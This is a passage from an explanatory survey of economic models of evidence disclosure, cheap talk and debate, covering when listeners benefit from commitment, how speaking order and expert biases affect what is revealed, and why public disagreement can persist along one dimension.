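But in another equilibrium, no professor shows any evidence and each earns 60, the overall average. If a professor did show good evidence, the dean would suspect him of also hiding bad evidence and pay him less than 60. Since no professor ever shows evidence, nothing corrects her suspicion. Her average loss is 594, compared with 294 in the first equilibrium.

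The truth-leaning condition rules this out. The dean has to take unexpected good evidence at face value and pay 102 for it, so professors who have it will show it. Hart and colleagues argue that truth has this slight advantage in practice, since some people reveal what they know by choice and others by accident. If a listener can't count on that, a promise to pay 90 for good evidence would still protect her against the bad equilibrium.

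Hart and colleagues also apply the result to a defendant's right to silence. In the United States, a jury may not hold a defendant's refusal to give information against him. A listener without commitment would normally draw some conclusion from silence, just as the dean lowers the salary from 60 to 50. Since the best policy with commitment does the same, they conclude that the law should allow such inferences. This follows if the only aim is an accurate verdict, but there are other reasons for the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

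### Where commitment does help

The result requires every speaker to want a higher reward. Hart and colleagues give an example in which a professor is equally likely to be either of two types. The first has no evidence, is worth 60 and wants the highest salary he can get. The second has bad evidence, is worth 30 and wants a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring duties he dislikes.

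Without commitment, the second professor won't reveal his evidence, since 60 is closer to his preferred 50 than 30 is. Both professors stay silent and earn 45, and the dean's average loss is 225. If she commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, he prefers to disclose, and her loss falls to 112.5. Hart and colleagues' 2015 version gives 70 as the best salary for silence, but that is right only if she must pay exactly 30 for bad evidence. If she pays 35 for bad evidence and 65 for silence, he is just willing to disclose, and her loss is only 25. She needs commitment for this because, once she hears nothing, she knows the professor is worth 60 and would rather pay that than 65.

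The main result assumes that each piece of evidence earns a definite reward rather than a lottery. *Evidence Games with Randomized Rewards*, a separate 2016 note by Hart and colleagues, covers lotteries. A lottery can help in the earlier example of the professor with good, bad or no evidence. Suppose the dean's loss is the squared error for salaries up to 90 but levels off below 4,000 for higher salaries. Her payoff is still single-peaked.

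The dean now promises 60 for silence, 90 for good evidence and, for bad evidence, a lottery that pays 30 with a 99 per cent chance and 3,030 otherwise. The lottery pays 60 on average, so a professor who cares only about the average is willing to show his bad evidence. The dean's average loss is below 10, compared with 150 before. But if the lottery came out at 3,030, she would want to break her promise. The scheme can't work with an ordinary squared loss, because her payoff is then concave and a lottery always gives her a larger average loss than paying its average for certain.

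Truth-leaning can also fail when the listener has only a few possible decisions. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives the example of an aviation regulator who must approve or reject an aircraft design. Half of all designs are bad, and the manufacturer has evidence of this for two-thirds of the bad ones. The regulator gains one point by approving a good design and loses two by approving a bad one, so she approves only if the chance that the design is good is at least two-thirds.

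If every manufacturer with bad evidence disclosed it, a silent manufacturer's design would have a 75 per cent chance of being good, and the regulator would approve it. Manufacturers with bad evidence would then hide it. In every equilibrium, enough of them hide it that she rejects silent manufacturers too. A manufacturer with bad evidence then loses nothing by disclosing it, so truth-leaning requires him to disclose it. But if they all did, she would approve silent manufacturers, and those with bad evidence would hide it again, so no truth-leaning equilibrium exists.

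The condition for choosing an equilibrium fails here, but the regulator still gains nothing from commitment, because her decision is yes or no. If she promised to approve silent manufacturers, all of them would stay silent, and she would lose half a point on average. She does better by rejecting everyone and getting zero, the same as without commitment. Jiang restores an equilibrium by assuming that the manufacturer is slightly unsure how the regulator values her options. A silent manufacturer then always has a small chance of approval, so he is no longer indifferent.

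### When the speaker can't tell the whole truth

A limit on the number of arguments violates one of Hart and colleagues' assumptions. A speaker who holds three aspects and may show only two can't reveal all his evidence, so a preference for the whole truth doesn't help him decide what to show.

For a yes-or-no decision with one speaker, the listener's best rule is credible even when there is a cap on how many aspects the speaker can show, so the listener gains nothing by fixing the rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein's theorem allows any set of possible statements, and their first example is the five-aspect problem with such a cap.

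The cap does make it harder to predict which equilibrium the parties will play. In the example based on Fishman and Hagerty's model, the seller can show only one of three test results. If the buyer expects him to show the earliest favourable result, he does best to show it. If she expects him to choose at random among his favourable results, he has no reason to do otherwise. Both are therefore equilibria without commitment, although the first leaves her better informed. Truth-leaning doesn't determine which is played, but the buyer could do so by committing to the order in advance.

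### What carries over to two opposed debaters

The theorems of Glazer and Rubinstein, Sher, and Hart and colleagues all concern one informed party. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extended the result to a class of problems with several informed parties, and found that neither commitment nor lotteries help the listener in that class. But their model assumes that each party's information is independent of the others'. The theorem doesn't apply to the five-aspect debate, because both debaters know the same five facts.

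For two opposed debaters, Glazer and Rubinstein show only that the particular rule in their table is credible. But the argument they later used for one speaker can be extended to any optimal rule for one argument and one reply. It again relies on indifference between moves, since a debater 1 with several winning openings doesn't care which he uses, and a debater 2 who is bound to lose doesn't care how he replies.

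1. Suppose that, under an optimal rule, debater 1 wins after certain exchanges although he usually doesn't deserve to, and that no change in these indifferent choices can put this right.
2. There must then be a group of undeserving states that can lead only to a certain set of exchanges, while fewer deserving states can lead to any exchange in that set.
3. The listener could change her rule so that debater 2 wins after every exchange in the set. Debater 1 would then lose in all the undeserving states in the group, and in at most the smaller number of deserving ones.
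4. The new rule would make fewer mistakes, so the old one can't have been optimal.

The same reasoning, with the sides reversed, applies to the exchanges after which debater 2 wins. With five aspects, any exchange that should never happen is compatible with some states that favour debater 1 and some that favour debater 2, so the listener can always hold a belief that supports the rule. All the rules with three mistakes are therefore credible, including the one in which every mistake favours debater 1.

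This argument doesn't cover debaters who speak at the same time. They sometimes have to choose at random in exact proportions to keep each other guessing, so they aren't free to adjust their choices to suit the listener. The argument also doesn't rule out the equilibrium with seven mistakes, so a listener who can't commit may still end up in it.

### An experiment on commitment

The theory assumes that people hide bad evidence whenever doing so benefits them. Osun and Ozbay, in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested a simple evidence game in which the outcome should have been the same with and without commitment. One person had evidence about the quality of his own work and wanted as much pay as possible. Another person set his pay and wanted it to match the quality.

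Osun and Ozbay found that commitment changed the outcomes, increasing the speaker's overall reward and helping the listener evaluate him more accurately. They explain this by *lying aversion*. Some people are uncomfortable hiding bad evidence and will show it even if that lowers their reward. A listener who can commit can take advantage of this by making sure that honesty doesn't lower their reward too much.

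In the dean's problem, suppose a professor with bad evidence dislikes hiding it as much as losing ten points of salary. If the dean doesn't commit to salaries in advance, the professor earns 30 by disclosing and 50 by staying silent, so he hides the evidence for the extra 20 points. If she commits, she can promise about 43 for bad evidence and 53 for silence. The professor is then just willing to disclose, and the dean's average loss falls from 150 to about 67. But once she has seen the bad evidence, she would rather pay 30, so the scheme fails if he doesn't trust her promise.

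This example explains the better evaluations but not the higher rewards, since the average salary is 60 with or without commitment. It also shows how much the equivalence result depends on the strength of people's preference for the truth. Hart and colleagues assume a preference only strong enough to break ties. If it is worth ten points of salary, the dean can more than halve her loss by fixing salaries in advance.

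## Speaking order when claims cannot be checked

So far the speakers have had documents, witnesses or drilled samples, but much advice comes with no such evidence. If every statement is cheap talk, the listener can rely only on the speakers' incentives, and she should believe a claim only if the speaker would not want to make it if it were false.

If the debaters can't prove their claims, the yes-or-no debate about the bridge is no more useful to the listener than a coin toss, whatever the order of speaking. Each debater can say the same things in all 32 states and wants the same decision in all of them. Any way of arguing that guarantees debater 1 a given chance of winning in one state therefore guarantees it in every state, and the same is true of debater 2, so the outcome can't depend on the facts.

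Cheap talk can help the listener only if what the speakers want depends partly on the facts. Economists usually call such speakers *experts*. A typical expert wants her to do somewhat more or less than the facts justify, and the size of that gap is his *bias*.

### One biased expert

Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on flood defences. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million dollars. An expert knows the right amount but always wants her to spend 10 million more. Each of them has a loss equal to the square of the difference between what she spends and what they want her to spend. If the minister believed the expert's figure, the expert would add 10 million to the right amount. If she subtracted 10 million to correct for this, he would add 20 million.

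Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel solved this problem in 1982. They found that the expert can't credibly give an exact figure but may be able to give a rough one. Here he can say "low" when the right amount is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The minister then spends 15 or 65, the middle of the reported range. When the right amount is exactly 30, the expert wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 he prefers 15 and above 30 he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

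With a bias of 10, he can't credibly distinguish more than two ranges. The minister's average squared error is 308, compared with 833 if she hears nothing.

### Two committees, together or in turn

*Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993) studies a legislature that refers a bill to two specialist committees. The committees have their own policy preferences, and their proposals are only advice because the legislature may amend them. The paper compares consulting the committees jointly, consulting them in sequence and consulting just one.

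Each committee has independent but imperfect information, which points one way or the other. According to the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008), committees disclose more when they report in sequence than when they report at the same time, and it makes little difference whether they lean the same way or opposite ways. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2002) cites examples as evidence that the order of speaking can matter a great deal.

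An example shows how hearing an earlier report can make a committee more honest. Suppose the right spending is 100 million if a flood is coming and nothing if it isn't, and the chance of a flood is 20 per cent. The listener spends 1 million for each percentage point of probability she gives to a flood. Two committees each have a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. The first committee wants to spend the same amount as the listener, and the second wants to spend 25 million more.

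If the two committees report at the same time, the second will predict a flood whatever its forecast. When its own forecast is dry, the first committee's forecast is probably dry too, so a false alarm raises spending only from about 2 million to 20 million, which the second committee likes. The listener knows this and ignores the second committee's report.

If the first committee has already predicted a flood, however, the listener's belief stands at 50 per cent, and the second committee's report will move spending to either 20 or 80 million. With a dry forecast, the second committee wants 45 million, which is closer to 20 than to 80, so it reports honestly. The listener's average squared error falls from 1,176 to 888.

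At some levels of bias, simultaneous reports work better than speaking in turn. If the second committee's bias is 15 instead of 25, it reports honestly when both committees report together, because a false alarm might coincide with a flood prediction from the first committee and push spending far too high. Once it has heard the first committee predict no flood, it no longer faces that risk, so it exaggerates. The error is 847 with simultaneous reports and 888 with sequential reports.

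### Two experts who know the right amount

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a listener advised by two biased experts. Both experts know the facts exactly, and each speaks once, the second after hearing the first. Krishna and Morgan proved that no equilibrium reveals everything the experts know. How much the listener learns depends on whether the experts are biased in the same direction.

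When both experts want too much spending, the second has no reason to correct a small overstatement by the first, because he also likes the higher spending it leads to. Krishna and Morgan found that the listener does at least as well consulting only the less biased expert as she does consulting both.

When two experts have opposite biases, the listener always benefits from consulting both. In the flood-defence example, suppose the first expert wants 10 million less than the right amount and the second wants 10 million more. The first names a figure, and the second accepts it or names another. The listener adopts the second expert's figure if it is below the first or at least 20 million above it. Otherwise, she keeps the first figure.

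The listener ignores counterclaims less than 20 above the first figure as self-serving, because the second expert would make them even if the first figure were correct. Suppose the right amount is 60, the first expert wants 50 and the second wants 70. If the first says 60, the second can do no better than accept, since the lowest counterclaim she would consider, 80, is just as far from 70 as 60 is. If the first says 55, the second answers 75, which is closer to 70 than 55 is. The first expert would have done better to tell the truth, because 60 is closer to 50 than 75 is.

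This breaks down near the top of the range. If the right amount is 95 and the first expert says 85, the second would need to name at least 105, but everyone knows that the right amount is never above 100, so the first expert gets exactly the spending he wants. No rule for a single round avoids the problem, because a second expert who could correct a slight understatement near 100 would also override a true figure.

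The listener can still learn a great deal. In one equilibrium, the first expert gives the exact figure up to 80 and says only "high" for anything above that, in which case the listener spends 90. Her average squared error is about 7, compared with 308 when she consults only one expert.

The range in which she can't learn the exact figure is twice as wide as the second expert's bias, so in equilibria of this kind she does better to let the less biased expert speak second. If that expert wanted only 2 million too much, she would learn the exact figure up to 96 million.

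Krishna and Morgan prove that opposite biases are not sufficient for full revelation in a single round. The rule in the example would reveal everything only if the right amount had no upper limit. Later summaries sometimes say that a single round does achieve full revelation, and Glynia (2022), in *Essays on Information Economics*, describes opposite biases as sufficient for it.

### Letting the first expert answer

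Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate can remove this gap when the biases are opposite, if it includes a chance of rebuttal. In the flood-defence example, the listener can keep the earlier rule for figures up to 80 and use the following one for higher figures:

1. The first expert names a figure, such as 90.
2. The second expert accepts it, names a lower one, or objects that it is too low. If he accepts 90, the listener spends 90. If he names a lower figure, she adopts that.
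3. If he objects, the first expert must answer either "100" or a much lower figure, which is 60 when he began with 90. The listener spends whatever he answers.

If 90 is correct, the first expert wants 80. Since 60 and 100 are equally far from 80, he is willing to answer 60. The second expert wants 100 but would end up with 60, so he accepts 90.

Now suppose the right amount is 95 and the first expert says 90. The first expert wants 85, so if the second expert objects, the first would rather answer 100 than 60. The second expert expects this and objects, since he prefers 100 to 90. The first expert ends up 15 away from the spending he wants, when telling the truth would have left him 10 away.

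The lower answer is always twice the original figure minus 120, so an honest first expert is indifferent between his two answers. If he understates at all, he prefers 100. Overstating doesn't help him either, because the second expert will lower an inflated figure only to the amount he wants himself, which is still above the right one. The listener therefore learns the exact amount over the whole range.

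With hard evidence, Debater 2 could not refute a true list of three reports. When claims cannot be checked, the second expert can object to a true figure as easily as to a false one. He refrains from objecting to a true figure because he can predict how the first expert would answer. An objection is therefore informative only if the first expert can reply to it, whereas with hard evidence one refutation is enough.

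The rule above also requires the listener to know the experts' exact biases, whereas in Lipman and Seppi's model she needed to know little more than that the speakers' preferences conflict. If the first expert actually wanted 12 million too little, he could understate a figure such as 95 million by 2 million and face no objection.

### Asking each expert about a different direction

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that two experts who report at the same time can typically reveal everything if the decision has more than one dimension, however large their biases are. The listener asks each expert only about a direction in which that expert's interests don't conflict with the listener's.

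Suppose the listener must now choose how much to spend on flood defences and roads, and the right amounts are 60 million and 40 million. Expert A wants 10 million too much for defences but the right amount for roads. Expert B wants 10 million too much for each. On a graph with defences on the horizontal axis and roads on the vertical one, the listener's best point is (60, 40), A's is (70, 40) and B's is (70, 50).

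Each expert is equally happy with all points on a circle around his own best point. A's circle through (60, 40) is vertical there, so A would want the listener to stay there if she could move only up or down. B's circle through the same point slopes down at 45 degrees there, so B would want her to stay if she could change only the split between defences and roads, not the total.

She therefore asks A for the total and B for the amount to spend on defences, and gives the rest to roads. If B honestly says 60, A can change only the spending on roads, so he truthfully reports a total of 100. If A honestly says 100, B can only shift money between the two uses. If he said 65, he would get (65, 35), which is further from (70, 50) than (60, 40) is. Both therefore tell the truth, and would still do so if their biases were 1,000 instead of 10.

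The method needs a different direction without conflict for each expert. If B wanted 10 million too little for defences and the right amount for roads, both experts would be trustworthy about roads but neither about defences. In Battaglini's terms, the experts' best points must be *linearly independent*, which means that they must not lie on a single line with the listener's best point. David Spector's model of repeated public debate also uses directions without conflict.

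Battaglini's 1999 draft opens with the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the United States House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules spoke almost entirely about health and the environment, and opponents about jobs. The two sides divided the subject between them, as in the model. But each side spoke about the issue it had the most reason to exaggerate, so the example doesn't show that they were trustworthy.

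Speaking in turn can upset this arrangement. In the spending example, suppose B hears A's total before naming an amount for defences. If A says 110, B's best answer is 65, and the listener spends 65 on defences and 45 on roads. A and B both prefer this to the result of telling the truth. When the reports were simultaneous, A could change only the spending on roads, but now A also has some influence over defences because B reacts to A's total. Battaglini's draft finds that full revelation can survive sequential reports only if the directions in which the experts' satisfaction rises fastest at the listener's best point meet an extra condition. The condition is easy to meet if A cares only about extra money for defences and B only about extra money for roads, because then neither reacts to what the other says.

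### How far full revelation depends on exact assumptions

In a fully revealing debate about a single amount, the listener often has to draw strange conclusions from exchanges that should never happen. When the first expert says 90, hears an objection and answers 60, the listener believes the right amount is 60, although nothing in the facts points to that figure. Battaglini objects that such beliefs are arbitrary. He tests equilibria by supposing that each expert has a tiny chance of mistaking the facts without knowing it. Disagreements then sometimes happen by accident, so the listener has to consider which mistake was most likely. Full revelation fails this test in one dimension but passes it in two, because there the listener combines the two reports and never has to decide which expert lied.

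A listener who could commit to her response in advance could threaten to choose something terrible for everyone whenever the experts disagreed. Battaglini points out that this threat would make full revelation much easier, but the listener would not want to carry it out. Commitment could therefore replace the arbitrary beliefs here.

As Glynia recounts, Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi (2008) showed that Battaglini's result depends crucially on the facts being able to take any value, without limits. In the spending example, suppose the right amounts are 60 for defences and nothing for roads. A reports a total of 60, and B falsely says that defences need 65. That would leave minus 5 for roads, so the listener knows that someone has lied, but not who. If she spends 65 on defences and nothing on roads, B gains from the lie.

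Glynia studies two experts who speak in turn about a single amount, each with noisy information. Full revelation is then impossible, but the listener can still learn everything the first expert knows if the experts' biases are opposite and everyone knows how the errors arise. Battaglini (2004) showed that with several dimensions, the listener can extract all the experts' information in a particular model with noise. Glynia also describes work by Lu (2017), who found that when the listener doesn't know how the errors arise, the equilibria that survive in one dimension are closer to consulting a single expert than to full revelation.

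### Experts who want to seem well informed

An expert with no stake in a decision may still hide what he knows because he wants a reputation for good judgement. In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) asked who should speak first in a committee of such experts. Each expert receives a signal that favours one of two possible states, and the people who hire experts later learn whether his statement was right. Everyone knows how accurate each expert's signals are on average.

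An expert then says whatever is most likely to prove right. He reports a signal that goes against the prevailing opinion only if it is strong enough to outweigh that opinion. Otherwise he repeats the opinion, and the listener learns nothing from him. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this *herding*. In *Professional advice* (2005), they found that even an expert with finely graded information conveys at most two messages in a related model.

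An old remedy is to have junior members speak first. In capital cases before the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, junior judges gave their opinions first so that senior judges would not intimidate them. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this order is best only in special circumstances, because several junior judges who agree can also deter a senior judge from disagreeing.

Suppose two junior experts are right 62 and 63 per cent of the time, and two senior ones 70 and 72 per cent. Both states are equally likely at first. If the juniors speak first and agree, they have about a 73 per cent chance of being right. Neither senior will then contradict them, even if both seniors have signals that point the other way and would together justify the opposite decision. Overall, when the juniors speak first, the listener decides correctly about 73 per cent of the time.

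If the seniors speak first, the listener decides correctly about 77 per cent of the time, as often as if she knew all four signals. When the seniors agree, they silence the juniors, but the juniors' signals could not have changed the decision. When the seniors disagree, opinion is almost evenly balanced, and the juniors can speak honestly wherever their signals matter.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that better experts can make the decision worse. If the juniors in the example were right only 55 and 56 per cent of the time, their agreement would no longer silence the seniors. With the juniors still speaking first, the listener would decide correctly about 74 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with the better juniors. With five or more experts of nearly equal but distinct reputation, no speaking order brings out all the relevant information.

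The listener could avoid herding in this example by asking all four experts at once. Each would report his own signal because he wouldn't know what the others thought. Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge that simultaneous reports are sometimes better in their model. Speaking in turn can help when opinion is one-sided from the start. If everyone begins 65 per cent sure of one state, an expert who is right 60 per cent of the time won't contradict the general view. But if an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time contradicts it first, opinion becomes balanced enough for the weaker expert to report honestly.

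## Repeated public debate and the reduction of disagreement to one dimension

In the debates discussed so far, experts advised a listener who made the decision. In many public debates the speakers also decide, so each side's audience is the other side. The two sides may even want the same results and disagree only about which policy will achieve them.

Spector (2000), in *Rational Debate and One-Dimensional Conflict*, studied repeated debate of this kind in a large population. Everyone has the same preferences but different beliefs about the consequences of a decision with several dimensions, such as how much to spend on each of several programmes. Spector showed that, under specific assumptions, public communication eventually makes their disagreement either vanish or become one-dimensional. In the second case, the policies that people favour all lie on a single line.

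*Why the Political World is Flat* (McMurray 2019) describes the participants as two groups with different *priors*, or beliefs held before any discussion. Glazer and Rubinstein describe two parties, each trying to move the other's position closer to his own. In each period, one party receives a signal about the facts and chooses whether to disclose it. The other considers why he is hearing it before he changes his mind. The debate settles when neither can move the other.

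People who share the same preferences may still mislead each other. A speaker who thinks the other side has misjudged the consequences will expect a better decision if he can move its beliefs closer to his own, even with a false report.

### Two groups in a plane

In an illustration that is not Spector's own, a town can fund a health programme and a school programme, each of which either works or doesn't. The right budget is 100 million dollars for a programme that works and nothing for one that doesn't. Everyone's loss is the sum of the squared errors on the two budgets, so someone who gives a programme a 40 per cent chance of working wants to spend 40 million dollars on it.

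The town has two groups, A and B, with these priors:

| Group | Both work | Only health works | Only school works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 24% | 24% | 36% |
| B | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |

On a graph with the health budget on the horizontal axis and the school budget on the vertical axis, A's best point is (40, 40) and B's is (60, 60). The town chooses the midpoint, (50, 50).

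Anyone in town may receive the findings of a study that nobody else can check. That person reports them in public, truthfully or not, and both groups revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

Suppose first that a study gives a single verdict on the two programmes together. If both work or neither does, the verdict is right 60 per cent of the time. If only one works, the verdict is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The town would spend 54.8 million on each programme if it believed a favourable verdict and 45.2 million if it believed an unfavourable one. A member of A who receives a favourable verdict wants 45 million for each, so he would call it unfavourable. A member of B who receives an unfavourable verdict wants 55 million for each, so he would call it favourable, and the town therefore can't believe either member.

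Now suppose a study compares the programmes and picks the better one. If exactly one programme works, the study picks it 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise, its choice is a coin toss. If the study favours health and the town believes it, A moves to (44.8, 35.2) and B to (64.8, 55.2), so the town spends (54.8, 45.2).

This message moves the budget as far as the favourable verdict did, but at right angles to the line between the groups. The member of A who received the study now wants (44.8, 35.2). If he tells the truth, each budget is 10 million too high for him, a loss of 200. If he says the study favoured schools, the town spends (45.2, 54.8), which is close to what he wants for health but 19.6 million too much for schools, a loss of 384. He therefore tells the truth, and so would a member of B.

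Spector calls this comparison *orthogonal* to the conflict. Battaglini's listener chose her questions on the same principle, but in Spector's model each group can learn from the other without anyone asking questions.

### Why the talk continues and where it stops

Comparisons remain credible no matter how many people have already reported. Over many studies, the share that favours health will approach 60 per cent if only the health programme works, 40 per cent if only the school programme does, and 50 per cent if both work or neither does. The order in which people report makes no difference.

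If only one programme works, the two groups end up agreeing completely. Otherwise, everyone learns that the programmes either both work or both fail, but not which. A then puts the chance that both work at 31 per cent (16 out of 52), and B puts it at 69 per cent. The groups' best points are now (31, 31) and (69, 69), further apart than when the debate began, although everyone has reported honestly and updated correctly.

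The only question left is whether both programmes work or neither does, and the groups can't discuss it usefully. Another verdict that is right 60 per cent of the time could bring each budget to about 41 or 59 million. Whatever their studies found, members of A want at most 40 million and will call their results unfavourable, while members of B want at least 60 million and will call theirs favourable.

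The town may have all the information it needs. If 101 people each held an independent verdict of this quality, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But a member of A whose verdict is favourable brings the budget closer to his own estimate by misreporting that verdict, whatever the others have said, so the verdicts never become common knowledge.

In the five-aspect debate, the listener could trust every argument but didn't have time to hear enough of them. Here, people can talk for as long as they like, but more time doesn't help once they distrust everything the others have left to say. Giving the decision to a separate, neutral listener who thought both programmes had an even chance wouldn't help either, because A's speakers would always tell her that the verdict was unfavourable, and B's that it was favourable.

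In the example, the groups agreed from the start about how the programmes compared. Suppose instead that B gives a 29 per cent chance that only health works and a 19 per cent chance that only school does, so its best point is (65, 55). The groups now disagree about both how well the programmes work overall and which is better. The first comparison is still credible, although its direction is no longer exactly at right angles to the line between the groups. If enough comparisons get through, the groups will come to agree about which programme is better and disagree only about how well the programmes work overall.

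But honesty is less secure in this version. Once both groups are almost sure that the programmes succeed or fail together, a study that favours schools slightly raises the total budget because of how B interprets it. A member of A then does slightly better by misreporting the study. So the full reduction to one dimension depends on exact features of the beliefs and studies, and a version with looser assumptions only approximates it.

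### Which assumptions matter

The dispute lasts only if nobody can check the claims. If people knew who had received a study, and the recipient could hide it but not falsify it, they could apply the sceptical inference from earlier models. They would assume that a member of A who showed nothing had a favourable verdict and that a silent member of B had an unfavourable one. All the verdicts would then become known, and enough of them would end the disagreement. Spector explains the result in terms of which messages are credible. This fits cheap talk better than hard evidence, although Glazer and Rubinstein's summary refers to disclosing signals and presenting evidence.

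The information must also be weak compared with the disagreement. Suppose that, after the town learns that the programmes stand or fall together, someone receives a verdict that is right 90 per cent of the time. A favourable verdict would lead the town to spend about 88 million on each programme, and an unfavourable one about 12 million. A member of A with a favourable verdict wants 80 million, so he reports it honestly. People can thus share strong information despite their disagreement, and a few such reports would bring the groups close to agreement.

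McMurray points out that the result also depends on having only two groups, each with uniform beliefs. With more groups, or with varied beliefs within each group, people could work out all the information by comparing different speakers' reports.

In the town, even a small third group that gives each programme an even chance could break the deadlock. Its members want 60 million for each programme after a favourable verdict and 40 million after an unfavourable one. Honest reports would produce amounts close to these, 59 and 41 million, so the members tell the truth. A and B can both learn from the third group if they know it is neutral. Two-sided conflict is therefore partly an assumption of the model as well as a result.

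Finally, people must have different priors. If everyone in the town had the same prior and the same preferences, nobody would gain by misleading anyone else, and honest discussion would lead them to agree. This fits Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people with the same prior who update by Bayes' rule can't disagree once their beliefs are common knowledge, however different their information.

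### Honest people who still fail to learn

When priors differ, there are obstacles besides distrust of motives. In Sethi and Yildiz's *Public Disagreement* (2012), each person combines a prior and a private signal into a belief and announces it truthfully. Everyone then updates and announces again, until nobody changes their mind. Sethi and Yildiz ask whether this process reveals all the private information.

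People can infer each other's signals from their announced estimates if they can observe each other's priors. Suppose someone gives her prior and her signal equal weight and announces an estimate of 60. A listener who knows her prior was 40 can infer that her signal was 80. But if he doesn't know her prior, he can't rule out that it was 70 and her signal was 50.

If the priors are independent as well as unobserved, later announcements add no information. Each person's second estimate combines their first one with what the other person said, and everyone could already predict the result. Some information therefore stays private even with unlimited rounds of talk.

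The outcome is different if each person's prior is correlated with someone else's. Her reaction to another person's estimate then depends on what she thinks that person's prior was, and this belief reveals her own prior. Except in special cases, the discussion eventually reveals all the information, but this takes more rounds and far more statistical skill than when priors are observable.

When priors are independent and hidden, communication works worst in large groups. If a fixed amount of information is spread over many people, each person's signal is so weak that almost everything in her announcement comes from her prior. Communication then fails, and people end up about as far apart as their priors.

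Knowing a speaker's prior thus has opposite effects in the two settings. Sethi and Yildiz's speakers are honest, so others who know a speaker's prior can extract the information from his announced opinion. In the town, people who know that a speaker belongs to A can tell which way he would like to mislead them.

Sethi and Yildiz also consider two social groups in which people know only the priors of their own group. Here too, all the information eventually comes out, but beliefs can drift apart before then. During that time, if the groups are large and otherwise identical, beliefs move closer together within each group, but the groups are further apart than if everyone knew all the priors or none. Members of a smaller group also have less accurate beliefs in the meantime, because they can fully interpret fewer of the announcements.

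One of their examples of lasting public disagreement comes from the 1995 murder trial of the American football star O. J. Simpson. Brigham and Wasserman repeatedly asked the same sample about his guilt. At jury selection, 54 per cent of white respondents and 10 per cent of black respondents said he was guilty or probably guilty. By the end of closing arguments the figures were 70 and 12 per cent, and after the verdict they were 63 and 15. After a year of shared public evidence, the gap was 48 percentage points, up from 44 at the start. These figures show that public disagreement can last, but not whether hidden priors, distrust or something else sustained it.

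### Counting the same opinion twice

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*, present a model in which opinions become one-dimensional without any suspicion. The people in the model have a *persuasion bias*, which means they don't allow for repetition in what they hear. If a friend repeats a view he originally got from them, they count it as new support.

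Suppose Ann and Carl each talk to Bob but not to each other. Their opinions on two issues start at (0, 0) for Ann, (90, 0) for Bob and (30, 90) for Carl, the corners of a triangle. In each round, everyone moves to the average of their own opinion and those they hear.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (90, 0) | (30, 90) |
| 1 | (45, 0) | (40, 30) | (60, 45) |
| 2 | (42.5, 15) | (48.3, 25) | (50, 37.5) |
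| 4 | (46.2, 22.9) | (47.2, 25.7) | (48.1, 28.5) |

By the fourth round, Bob is almost exactly halfway between Ann and Carl on both issues. Differences between people who talk directly shrink quickly, but the difference between Ann and Carl shrinks more slowly because they influence each other only through Bob. That difference soon accounts for nearly all the remaining disagreement, so the opinions fall almost on a line.

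If the original opinions were equally well informed, the best estimate would be their average, (40, 30). Ann could reach it in two rounds by working out Carl's opinion from how Bob's opinion first changed. But all three count repeated opinions again, so they converge on about (47, 26), which is too close to Bob's original opinion. Bob's opinion has a weight of three-sevenths in the final result, and Ann's and Carl's have two-sevenths each, only because Bob has more contacts. DeMarzo and colleagues call this *social influence*.

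The two explanations differ on whether the dispute eventually ends. In Spector's model, a one-dimensional dispute can last forever because people have stopped believing each other. In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, people keep listening and eventually agree, though possibly on the wrong answer, so the one-dimensional pattern is temporary. If people remain equally far apart after decades of discussion, Spector's model fits better, unless new disagreements keep arising.

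### Left and right in politics

Spector suggests that the result may be related to the one-dimensional pattern of political conflict in many countries. McMurray collects evidence for this pattern. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that one dimension correctly predicts almost 90 per cent of votes in the US House and Senate. Another study found that nearly 90 per cent of the policy positions of 80 parties in 17 countries over 25 years fit on a single dimension. For voters' opinions, the figure in one study was 80 per cent.

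The figures for Congress are less striking if many votes are lopsided, because a forecaster could then do well by predicting that everyone votes with the majority. Even so, there is no obvious reason why views on taxes, schools and social security should correlate at all.

Issues also line up in much the same way in different places, and this is the basis of McMurray's main objection to Spector. In Spector's model, the final line runs in the direction of the groups' initial disagreement, so a country whose groups began with a different disagreement should combine issues differently. McMurray makes the same objection to DeMarzo and colleagues, because their line depends on people's initial opinions and on who talks to whom.

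McMurray's own explanation is that some issues are logically related. In a recession, for example, a government can increase spending and a central bank can cut interest rates. If the economy works roughly as Keynesian theories predict, both measures will probably help, and if more classical theories are right, both will probably be wasteful, so people who support one are likely to support the other. The same logic applies in every country, so the same positions should go together in each.

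He builds this into a model of elections in which voters want whatever is best for everyone but have different private information about what that is. Two candidates choose positions on two issues. If the right answers to the two issues tend to go together, there are two equilibria. In one, the candidates differ along the line that combines the related answers, and in the other, along the line at right angles to it. Only the first is stable, and even a weak relation between the issues produces it. The model also predicts that candidates will be more consistent across issues than voters, which matches the figures above.

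This explains the direction of the line better than Spector's model does. But Spector's model explains why public debate fails to resolve the disagreement, and McMurray's doesn't, because his voters don't discuss their information with each other. Both explanations could be right. If A's doubts about both programmes come from a general doubt about public spending, similar doubts could produce the same line in other towns, and distrust could then make it persist.

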